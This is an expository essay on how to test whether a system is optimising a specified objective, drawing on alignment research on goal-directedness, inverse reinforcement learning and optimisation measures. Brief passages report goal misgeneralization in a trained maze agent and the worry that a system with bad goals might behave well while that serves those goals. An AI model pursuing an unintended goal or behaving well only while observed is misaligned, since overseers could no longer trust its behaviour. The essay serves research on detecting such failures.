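# Testing whether a system is optimising a given objective at a given time

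## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Optimisation in mathematics means finding the input that makes some function as large or as small as possible. Biologists, economists and engineers also use the word for what real systems do, as when they describe cells that optimise growth, firms that optimise profit and controllers that optimise fuel use. An observer who has specified such a quantity in advance can ask whether a particular system is raising or lowering it, when, and how well. We can call this the matching problem, which is to determine how far a system that changes over time is solving a specified optimisation problem.

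Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a system is optimising a given objective at a given time. *Defining optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, notes that the field lacks an accepted formal definition of an optimising system, though people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, find no established method for attributing goals to artificial agents. Several partial tests exist, but comparing them requires a common vocabulary.

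### Three systems

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule, deterministic or random, for how the state changes over time. Take a ball in a bowl. Its state is its position *x* and its velocity *v*, since position alone does not settle where the ball goes next. For a shallow bowl whose height at *x* is *h*(*x*), with gravity *g* and friction *c*, the rule is roughly

d*x*/d*t* = *v*,  d*v*/d*t* = −*g* *h*′(*x*) − *c* *v*.

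The ball's sequence of states from release to rest is a trajectory. An objective is a function whose value the system might be raising or lowering, and the obvious candidate here is height. The essay *The ground of optimization* counts a ball in a valley as a simple optimising system because it ends up at the bottom from any starting point in the valley, even if someone nudges it on the way.

However, the ball overshoots the bottom and climbs the far side, so its height does not fall steadily. Friction steadily reduces the ball's energy per unit of mass, ½*v*² + *g* *h*(*x*), at the rate *c* *v*². While the ball is climbing, it is lowering its energy and raising its height, so whether it is optimising then depends on which of the two the observer specified as the objective.

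A thermostat adds a choice between actions, which are switching a heater on and switching it off. Suppose it switches the heater on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when the room rises above 21. The state is the temperature and the position of the switch. A natural objective is to keep the temperature's average squared distance from 20 degrees small. The constraints, or limits on what the system can do, are that the heater has one power setting and cannot cool. An objective and the options that the constraints allow make up an optimisation problem. The thermostat's switching rule is a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, though here every probability is zero or one.

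The third system is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be seeking cheese. It is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for the next state, a reward, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The defining assumption of an MDP is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, the states are the squares of a grid, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. If the only reward is +1 for collecting the cheese, an optimal policy follows any shortest path to it, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states for a maze of this sort. A mouse that can smell the direction of the cheese but cannot see where it is faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and its best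 policy depends on what it can infer from the smell.

### The test as a function

A test for optimisation takes five inputs and returns a number:

degree = *M*(system, objective, window, baseline, record).

The system needs a boundary, which can be drawn around the thermostat alone or around the thermostat, heater and room together. *The ground of optimization* treats the whole as the system and does not look for a part that does the optimising, because many systems, such as a growing tree, have no such part. Another Dovetail page, *Optimizer*, proposes a way to find the part where one exists. It compares two states that differ only in one region, and if one state leads to optimisation and the other does not, it counts that region as the optimiser. The proposal is useful, but it counts too many things as optimisers. Cutting a heater's power cable stops it warming the room, so the cable would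 count, though few people would call it the optimiser. *The ground of optimization* discusses the same problem using the example of a human liver, since a person could not go on making money without one.

The window is the period over which the test scores behaviour. It matters because a system can stop optimising, as a thermostat does when the power fails. *The ground of optimization* therefore suggests defining an optimising system as one that tends towards its target "up to time T".

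A baseline is the behaviour against which the test measures success, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. On a mild day when the room would stay at 20 degrees anyway, a thermostat set to 20 degrees scores no better than having no thermostat, but it scores much better than random switching, which would overheat the room.

The last idea is the record, which consists of the observed states, or of observations and actions. A single turn towards the cheese is weak evidence that a mouse is seeking it, since a mouse choosing by coin toss would turn that way half the time. The probability of such a mouse making ten correct turns out of ten is about one in a thousand.

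With these inputs fixed, the simplest measure is a rescaled score,

degree = (*J* − *J*₀) / (*J*\* − *J*₀),

where *J* is what the system achieved on the objective, *J*₀ what the baseline achieves and *J*\* the best that the constraints allow. It gives 1 for perfect performance and 0 for performance no better than the baseline. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply a case small enough to work by hand. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse observes which, and it makes one move. Obtaining the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A random mouse averages 0 and a perfect one 1, so the rescaled score is 0.6.

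MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better one predicts the mouse's moves by supposing that it is optimising for cheese, with some allowance for error, than by supposing that it moves at random. The best prediction that assumes optimisation gives an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for the one that assumes random moves. The difference is 0.19 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits of information), which is 28 per cent of the 0.69 that a perfect mouse would score. The same mouse scored 60 per cent on the previous measure, and both figures are correct because that measure concerns payoff while this one concerns evidence.

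Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness is an objective measure. In their view, a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models. A tester can accept much of this, because the degree depends on the measure and the five inputs, and someone has to choose them. But two people who make the same choices and have the same record will compute the same number, and they can then check whether it holds up on a new record.

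### Four claims that come apart

The sentence "the mouse is optimising for cheese" can express at least four claims:

1. *Good outcomes.* The system reaches states that score well on the objective.
2. *Best actions.* At each step the system does something that no available alternative would beat.
3. *Prediction.* The hypothesis that the system is optimising the objective predicts its actions better than a rival hypothesis does.
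4. *Representation.* Something inside the system stands for the objective and guides what the system does.

The ball satisfies the claim about good outcomes if the objective is low height and the time window is long enough. It has no actions to compare with alternatives. The objective predicts where the ball will come to rest, but the equations of motion predict its whole path, including where it stops. The ball contains no representation of the bottom of the bowl.

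The thermostat also achieves good outcomes, but its actions are not the best available. When the room is at 19.5 degrees and falling, it leaves the heater off, although switching it on would bring the room closer to 20. If the objective also penalised each use of the switch, some waiting would be sensible. The description "it keeps the room near 20" predicts the thermostat's behaviour well enough on a cold morning, but a device description, which maps inputs directly to outputs without mentioning a goal, predicts exactly when it will switch.

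Whether the thermostat represents its objective depends on how strictly "represents" is defined. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* requires that a system can be separated into a goal and a process that pursues it, and the dial and the switch arguably meet that standard. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set a stricter one. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A thermostat does no such search, so it does not qualify. Neither does their own example, a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does no searching, since the person who designed it did that. Under this definition, good behaviour alone cannot make a system an optimiser, because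 the definition concerns internal structure.

In the mouse example, almost any combination of these claims can be true or false. A mouse that starts twelve steps from the cheese and takes a shortest path makes only best moves, but an observer who watches for ten steps records no success. In a maze with no cheese, a case that Rajcic and Søgaard raise, every move is equally good, so the claim about best actions holds for any behaviour, and the objective predicts nothing. A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 has bad outcomes and takes bad actions, but MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it the same 0.19 nats as a mouse that runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8, because the cheese's location predicts the moves of both equally well. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that giving worse-than-random performance a negative sign would distinguish the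 two mice.

In real data too, a system's actions can improve while its outcomes get worse. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through small grids written out as text. Some of these grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. With the key there, 76.0 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 74.3 per cent in matching grids without it, but only 71.4 per cent of its runs reached the goal, compared with 75.5 per cent. Both gaps are small (accuracy varied by about 16 points from run to run), so this is weak evidence about the effect of keys, but it does illustrate how a run made up mostly of good moves can still fail.

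Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to guide a simulated mouse through randomly generated mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The network reached the cheese competently in those mazes, so anyone testing the objective "reach the cheese" would have found good outcomes and successful predictions. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues call the cheese the intended objective and the corner the behavioural objective, meaning the one the agent appears to optimise. Even the corner does not fully explain how such networks behave. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network from the same work, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right, and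 found that it went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

This gap between the objective in training and the objective in behaviour is a main reason researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, want a test. Langosco and colleagues argue that rewarding a system for one thing does not guarantee that it will learn to pursue that thing, and that a capable system with the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incompetent one because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that training might produce an optimiser where nobody meant to build one. MacDermott and colleagues say a measure would help companies and researchers track how goal-directed their systems are, for safety evaluations and regulation. Arghal and colleagues doubt that watching behaviour can be enough, because a system with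 bad goals might behave well for as long as that served those goals.

### Testing an objective and inferring one

Everything so far assumes that someone has supplied the objective, but often nobody can. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) observes that the vast majority of systems that nobody built have no known objective, and that even in neurobiology an organism's basic goal can remain hard to identify. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this situation. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The main difficulty they identify is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, always including one that is zero everywhere.

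A test starts with a given objective and measures the degree to which the system is optimising it, which may be zero, whereas inference starts with the behaviour and produces an objective. Classical inference assumes that the behaviour is optimal for some objective, which a test does not assume. Biologists do both. According to *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024), several studies have checked whether measured reaction rates in a cell's metabolism, in a steady state, agree with candidate objectives such as high efficiency. The paper identifies only one earlier proposal for the harder task of inferring an objective from molecular data that change over time.

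MacDermott and colleagues compared the two in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the goal in stages from one square to a strip of squares, and at each stage took a policy that was optimal for the current reward. When they tested the policy against that reward, its score fell as the goal grew, because many policies do well when the goal is easy, and success is then weak evidence of optimisation. When they instead used an algorithm to search for the objective that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so an objective that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the reward for which it was optimal.

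## Why almost any system can be described as optimising something

A test of whether a system optimises a given objective is worth running only if some objectives can fail it. An observer who chooses the objective after watching the system can always find one that passes, because there are a few simple methods for constructing an objective that any given behaviour optimises perfectly.

### Objectives made to fit

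Suppose a mouse makes ten moves, each to the left or to the right. An observer lists the moves, then defines an objective that awards one point for each move that matches the list. The mouse scores ten and no other sequence scores as many, so the mouse has maximised the objective. This would be true even if the mouse had chosen each move by tossing a coin. *Defining optimization*, by Dovetail researchers, compares this method to the argument that any series of choices maximises some utility function. It says this is not a serious challenge to a definition of optimisation, but that a good definition should deal with it.

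Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the recipe from a list of past moves to a whole policy. For a policy π that picks one action π(*s*) in each situation *s*, they define the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

For any policy π, we can define a move-matching reward, which gives a system the full reward at each step where it makes the move π would make. A system that follows π collects the full reward at every step, so no other policy can earn more.

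A constant objective, which gives every outcome the same value, takes even less work, since every behaviour maximises it, as in the maze without cheese. A tester can reject such an objective before collecting any data, because the best possible performance equals the baseline's, which makes the rescaled score from the previous section 0/0, or undefined.

Even a rock can be described as "preferring" to sit still. If sitting still is the only thing it can do, that is the best available option under every objective. If the observer imagines alternatives, such as rolling left or right, an objective that rewards staying put will fit. If someone kicks the rock and it rolls, the observer can amend the objective to reward rolling when kicked. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) add that one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a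 rock, or that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

These constructions have come up in a debate about AI. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes the view that an agent does best by giving consistent numerical values to whatever it cares about and maximising their expected sum. It then recounts a reply by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which starts from the observation that any behaviour does this for some utility function, even the behaviour of a creature that just twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reply to two premises, that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts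 this argument but says it misses an important connection between consistent choice and goals.

For the matching problem, the claim that a system maximises some objective is uninformative because it is true of every system. A claim has to name a particular objective before it can be false. The mouse's ten moves have 1,024 possible sequences, each with its own move-matching objective, so one of these objectives will fit whatever the mouse does. If the mouse tosses a coin for each move, an observer who names one objective beforehand has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect fit, but an observer who names a hundred has a chance of about one in ten.

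### Physical laws as objectives

Some fitted objectives are less contrived. The damped ball in the bowl loses energy until it comes to rest, and many systems that settle down have a quantity that behaves like this energy. A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that is zero at a resting point, positive elsewhere, and never rises along any path the system takes. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) explains that one can prove the resting point is stable by finding such a function, without solving the equations of motion. If the function strictly falls everywhere except at the resting point, nearby paths also converge on that point.

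Converse theorems run in the other direction. They start from a stable resting point and prove that a suitable function exists. According to Kellett, mathematicians had largely settled the matter for ordinary differential equations by the end of the 1950s. Finding the function explicitly is still hard for most systems, but for linear ones it takes only algebra, and the algebra shows how little the function's existence means. Take a ball in a parabolic bowl, in units that give the rule

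d*x*/d*t* = *v*,  d*v*/d*t* = −*x* − *v*.

The ball's energy, ½*x*² + ½*v*², falls at the rate *v*². But 1.5*x*² + *xv* + *v*² also falls, at the rate *x*² + *v*². For any quadratic rate that is positive away from rest, one can find a function that falls at that rate. The ball therefore minimises infinitely many other quantities in the same sense that it minimises energy, and nobody would propose most of them as a goal.

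A theorem by the mathematician Charles Conley extends this to systems that never settle at a point. It relies on the idea of a chain recurrent state. As *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) explains, a state is chain recurrent if one can leave it and get back by following the system's rule for a while, making a tiny jump, following the rule again, and so on, however small the jumps have to be. Resting points and states on cycles are chain recurrent, and so are the states in many more complicated motions. Conley proved that any flow on a compact space (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) has a function that stays constant along paths made up of chain recurrent states and strictly falls along every other path. *The random case of Conley's theorem* (Liu, 2007) proves a similar result for systems with random dynamics.

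The proof in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (2017), for systems that move in discrete steps, shows where the function comes from. Each attractor, a set that draws in the states around it, has a matching repeller that states move away from. For each attractor, one builds a function that is 0 on the attractor, 1 on the repeller, and decreases as the system moves from the repeller to the attractor. One then adds these functions together with rapidly shrinking weights. The "objective" is therefore derived from where the system goes, and is constructed so that the system lowers it. A ball without friction keeps returning to every state, so all states are recurrent and the function is constant. In *Defining optimization*, the Dovetail researchers accept that systems with attractors count as optimisers, but say that agents are the more interesting class.

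The principle of stationary action defines an objective over whole paths. For the frictionless ball, the action is kinetic minus potential energy, ½*v*² − *g* *h*(*x*) per unit of mass, added up over the window. If the ball's real path is altered slightly while its positions at the start and end of the window stay fixed, the action does not change to first order in the size of the deviation.

People often call this the principle of least action, which makes it sound like optimisation, but a stationary value need not be a minimum. Let the bowl be parabolic, so that the ball swings with angular frequency ω, and add to its path the deviation *a* sin(π*t*/*T*) over a window of length *T*. The action changes by

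(*a*²*T*/4) (π²/*T*² − ω²).

This is positive only if *T* is shorter than π/ω, the time the ball takes to cross the bowl once. Over a longer window, this deviation lowers the action while faster wiggles raise it, so the real path neither minimises nor maximises it. The calculation also takes the ball's final position as given, whereas a system pursuing a goal would have to bring about its final position.

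The principle in this form fails when there is friction, but multiplying the quantity being added up by *e*^(*ct*), where *c* is the friction coefficient, repairs it. The path that makes the total stationary is then exactly the path of the damped ball. This objective weights later moments more heavily, at a rate set by the friction, so it was plainly built from the equation of motion.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a level of skill

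Real agents make mistakes, and allowing for mistakes gives the observer still more freedom in choosing which objective to attribute to them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward and a "planner" that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy.

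This affects tests as well as inference. A tester who fixes the objective but not the planner can never get a negative result, because any failure can be attributed to incompetence. A rock at the foot of a hill, for example, could be described as trying to reach the top but lacking the ability. More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The consequences could be severe for a machine that infers a person's reward in order to serve it. Drawing on a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the machine follows, its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward it cannot rule out.

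One would usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. They then show that several absurd pairs are close to the simplest available. For a mouse that always runs to the cheese, the pairs are these:

| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies |
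|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy | The mouse wants nothing |
| 1 for the observed move, 0 for others | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | The mouse is perfectly rational |
| −1 for the observed move, 0 for others | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | The mouse is perfectly irrational |
| −1 for reaching the cheese | Does its best to lower its reward | The mouse hates cheese and always fails to avoid it |

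The first three pairs, though absurd, are each at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, because two short programs can turn that simplest pair into any of them. The first program produces the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and the second produces the absurd pair from the policy. The pair in the last row is the natural one (the mouse likes cheese and pursues it) with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, so these two have nearly the same length.

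A few extra instructions can matter. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. But when two pairs are nearly equal in length, which one is shorter can depend on the programming language, so an observer who relied on that difference could reach a different conclusion about whether the mouse likes cheese by choosing a different language.

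Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for making them. These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is considerably more complex than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. If brains work by combining something like a goal with something like a planner, the reasonable pair might itself be that program. Even then, the proven result would hold, and the absurd pairs would be only slightly more complex.

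Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Counting running time as well as length need not penalise the move-matching reward. A planner that compares all the moves has to run the policy once for each, but Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this with a planner that recognises the move-matching program and runs the policy only once. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex excludes the first three rows of the table, but one can still balance their complexity by using the zero reward in some situations and the move-matching reward in others.

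An assumption about the planner does help. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to *e*^(β × value), where the rationality parameter β sets how sharply it favours better actions. If the rewards are +1 for cheese and −1 for missing it, the formula fits the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 when β = 0.69. It fits equally well if the rewards are swapped and β is −0.69. The same data therefore fit a mouse that hates cheese, unless we require β to be positive.

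Weaker assumptions can also narrow down the possible rewards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a method that learns the planner from data but pushes it towards optimal planning, which counts against the negated reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) takes the planner as given and allows it to be irrational, meaning that it returns a suboptimal policy for at least one reward. The only rewards that remain possible are those for which this planner would produce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they specify what counts as approximately rational and can't be inferred from behaviour, however much is observed. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

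Another option is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, though the objectives are opposite. Her decision procedure would distinguish them, because an Alice who wants the money estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, while an Alice who wants to lose estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. But the observer must first know which parts of Alice's brain represent the cards and her chances of winning.

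### How the boundary creates or removes a goal

The observer also decides what counts as the system, and Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that this decision can create or remove a goal. Goal-directed systems reach the same end from many starting points. If a mouse is equally likely to start on any of 64 squares and always ends at the cheese, the uncertainty about its position (entropy) falls from six bits to zero.

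But the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the world at the end would still reveal where the mouse began. The six bits must have moved to something the observer is not tracking, such as the mouse's memory or the heat it gave off. Samengo argues that, in general, a system can have a goal only if it exports information about its starting state across its boundary. To reach the goal repeatedly, it must also keep importing order and exporting disorder.

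Her clearest example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, so all the gas ends up on the left. An observer who counts only the gas as the system sees its entropy fall and can say that the gas "wants" to shrink. But the demon must remember where each molecule came from in order to work the door. An observer who includes the demon and its memory in the system sees the entropy stay constant, and the gas no longer seems to have a goal.

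The damped ball behaves the same way. Its energy falls because friction heats the bowl and the air. If we include these in the system, the total energy is constant and there is nothing to minimise. Conley's function becomes constant too, because an isolated mechanical system with a bounded range of states eventually returns close to nearly every state it has been in, which makes every state chain recurrent. This return may take far longer than any practical window, so such a system can still show something like optimisation for a time.

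Samengo goes further and claims that falling entropy and goal-directed behaviour always go together, with the goal being whatever small set of states the system ends up in. This definition is so permissive that a hot stone cooling in snow has the goal of being cold. It is still stricter than the move-matching recipe, because it requires many starting points. As she notes, a single trip from one place to another doesn't show that a car drives itself. She also thinks that observers should ascribe goals only where doing so gives good predictions with little effort. If the demon regularly stops working for a while, shrinking becomes a poor description of the gas's goal.

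According to Abel and colleagues, any judgement that something is an agent depends on four choices. One is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, the stick can count as part of either. The other choices are which causal variables determine whether an action originates in the system, which principle separates meaningful goals from trivial ones, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For instance, a policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule does.

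Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and conclude that agency exists only relative to a frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and have no formal proof. As with Rajcic and Søgaard's view of goal-directedness, an answer can still be wrong once someone has chosen a frame, just as it can for velocity.

### Fixing the objective in advance

Naming an objective before watching the system removes much of this freedom. The observer can no longer copy the objective from the record, and some objectives will fail for every system of a certain kind. Milionis and colleagues study rules by which players in a game adjust their strategies, and ask whether play always ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They show that for one variant of rock-paper-scissors, no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule can guarantee this. Conley's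 theorem still supplies a function that never increases under the players' dynamics, but under any such rule the objective named in advance, reaching a Nash equilibrium, fails from some starting points.

A stated objective still leaves the observer to choose the variables, the system's boundary and the baseline. "Keep the temperature near 20" could refer to the temperature at the sensor or the average over the room, and a thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor may do well on one and badly on the other. If the objective is to have all the gas on the left, the outcome is the same wherever the observer draws the boundary, but the observer credits the gas alone if the boundary excludes the demon and both together if it includes the demon. The baseline can determine whether there is anything to measure. A ball at rest in the bottom of a bowl has reached the lowest possible height, which is a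 perfect score if the baseline is staying where it was released, but the score is undefined (0/0) if the baseline is any other ball released there.

The tester also has to limit how complex the objective may be. An engineer who has read a robot's program can write down its move-matching reward before the trial, and the robot will maximise that reward in every new trial. But this reward only restates the program. One remedy is to limit the objective's length. In a maze of 100 squares with four possible moves on each, a table of moves takes 200 bits, while naming the square with the cheese takes seven. Predicting moves from the goal also requires a program that finds the shortest path, which may make the goal description at least as long as the table for a single maze. Over a thousand mazes, however, the tables take 200,000 bits, while the tester counts the path-finding program only once.

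A limit on length excludes the table but not Armstrong and Mindermann's version of the trick, in which the objective awards a point for whichever move a search for cheese would choose. That objective is almost as short as the cheese objective and the search combined. The tester can exclude it by allowing objectives to depend only on the mouse's position, not on its moves. Under this restriction, no objective can make it strictly best for a mouse to shuttle forever between two squares when it could stay on either. For leaving to be strictly better than staying on both squares, each square would have to be worth more than the other, which is impossible. An objective could make shuttling strictly best only if the tester added a record of the mouse's past moves to the description of its position.

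## Measuring optimisation by where a system ends up

Once an observer has fixed an objective, the most direct test is to see where the system ends up. But a good final state doesn't by itself show optimisation, since a ball that someone sets down at the bottom of a bowl is as low as it can be without having done anything. Outcome tests therefore compare the final state with something else. Alex Flint's test measures how many other starting states would have led the system to the same place. Eliezer Yudkowsky's measures how likely such a good outcome would have been without any optimisation.

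### A large basin and a small target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. For the ball in the bowl, the basin is every combination of position and velocity from which the ball stays inside the bowl, and the target is rest at the bottom. If the ball is pushed, it still comes to rest there unless the push sends it over the rim.

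The condition about disturbances matters only when disturbances keep coming. A single push just puts the ball in another state, and if that state lies in the basin, the ball will reach the bottom like any other ball that starts there. But if someone shakes the bowl constantly, the ball never comes to rest, even though no single shake throws it out.

Flint's software example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and takes small steps that lower (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next step starts to correct it, whereas most programs would crash or return a wrong answer. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but the code he prints doesn't reach √2 from all of them, so a tester has to measure the basin even for a program this short. A guess of 1 or 10 leads to √2, but −1 leads to −√2,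 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, and 30 overshoots by more at each step.

Flint's main example of a system that does not optimise is a set of billiard balls bouncing around a table. If someone moves one ball, they all come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have. But whether the balls count as optimising depends on the target. If the objective is low kinetic energy, the target is every state in which the balls are still, and they reach it from any starting state, even if someone nudges them along the way.

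Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. Suppose a robot has the goal of getting a ball to the bottom of a valley. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it, so the ball and robot together can overcome more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. But the robot also adds weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its memory might disable it or reverse its goal. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target, which is true of the robot but not of the ball. Flint's definition gives no way to weigh these gains and losses against each other, so it does not yield a single number for how strongly a system optimises.

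### Counting optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), does yield a number. The observer ranks all possible outcomes by the objective, finds what share of them are at least as good as the one the system reached, and takes a logarithm:

bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

Suppose a system reaches one of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, and only four, including the one it reached, are at least that good. Their share of the total is 1/256, which gives 8 bits. Reaching the single best outcome would give 10 bits, and reaching the worst would give none. Each extra bit means the share is half as large.

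The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it can mislead when some outcomes are much better than others. Suppose a mouse faces three equally weighted outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10. A mouse that always gets 9 scores 0.58 bits. A mouse that gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise averages 0.79 bits, although its average reward is 5 rather than 9.

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, looked for a version that takes the size of these differences into account. One candidate measures every outcome's value from the worst outcome, then uses the fraction of the baseline's expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7, reaching the best gives 2 bits, because it supplies 7 of the total 28. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that never happens raises the score to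 almost 3 bits. They say that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but on their wording it moves the score towards Yudkowsky's count, which is 3 bits here. Their reason for rejecting the candidate still holds, since an impossible outcome should not affect the score.

Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence of optimisation, because the score measures how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimising. A commenter on his essay objected that we also need to know how likely the outcome would be if an optimiser were present. If any optimiser that might be there would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against one, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

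Another commenter pointed out that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A program that draws 1,024 outcomes at random and keeps the best has a 63 per cent chance of achieving 10 bits. That score is a fair measure of whether the program reaches good outcomes, but judging how well it searches requires comparing the score with the number of draws.

### Adding dimensions that do nothing

Both measures compare the size of the target with the size of the space around it, and an observer can change that comparison by describing the system differently. For example, adding a binary coordinate that the system always sets to zero doubles the 1,024 outcomes above to 2,048. If the target still contains four outcomes, the score rises from 8 bits to 9. A hundred such coordinates would raise it to 108 bits, although the system would be no better at anything useful. Flint's basin also grows, because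 it now includes starting states in which the coordinate is one.

The ninth bit appears only if the objective ranks outcomes higher when the coordinate is zero. If the coordinate doesn't affect the ranking, eight of the 2,048 outcomes are at least as good as the one reached, which again gives 8 bits. An observer who named the objective in advance, without mentioning the coordinate, therefore cannot inflate the score this way. Weighting outcomes by how likely they would be without the system also helps, because a coordinate that would have been zero anyway then adds nothing to the score.

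These remedies do not cover every case. Suppose the objective is for a variable to be zero, and a program's only job is to set it to zero. If all values of the variable count equally, the program scores 8 bits when the variable has eight binary digits and 64 bits when it has 64, though the task is just as easy. The score measures how narrow the target is, and a narrow target can be easy to hit. Requiring the simplest adequate description of the states would rule out some padding, but observers can disagree about which description is simplest.

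### The bottle cap

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan criticised definitions that count a system as optimising an objective if the objective's value is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. By such definitions, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would probably evaporate or spill. If water had a one in 1,000 chance of staying in an uncapped bottle for a month, the cap would score about 10 bits. Like Hubinger and colleagues, Filan attributes the optimisation to the cap's designer instead.

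Flint replies that the capped bottle fails his definition. The basin and the target are both the set of states in which the water is inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin. If someone moves a water molecule outside, it has no tendency to return. This reply works for an ordinary cap, but a spring-loaded lid that closes when released would meet the definition, just as the ball in the bowl does. Flint would presumably accept this, since he counts the ball as a weak optimising system.

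Filan considers the cap a weak counterexample to Yudkowsky's view, which also requires that the system be better described as an optimiser than in mechanical terms. He thinks the human liver is a stronger counterexample because it is hard to describe mechanically. He concludes that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, ideally so that one could recognise an optimiser from its code without running it. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

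One commenter suggested a behavioural difference instead. A superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle, would do no better than an ordinary cap on a quiet shelf, so one outcome there cannot distinguish them. But it would stay on in many situations where someone was trying to remove it. To detect this, a tester would have to vary the surroundings and count how often each cap stays on.

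### What would have happened otherwise

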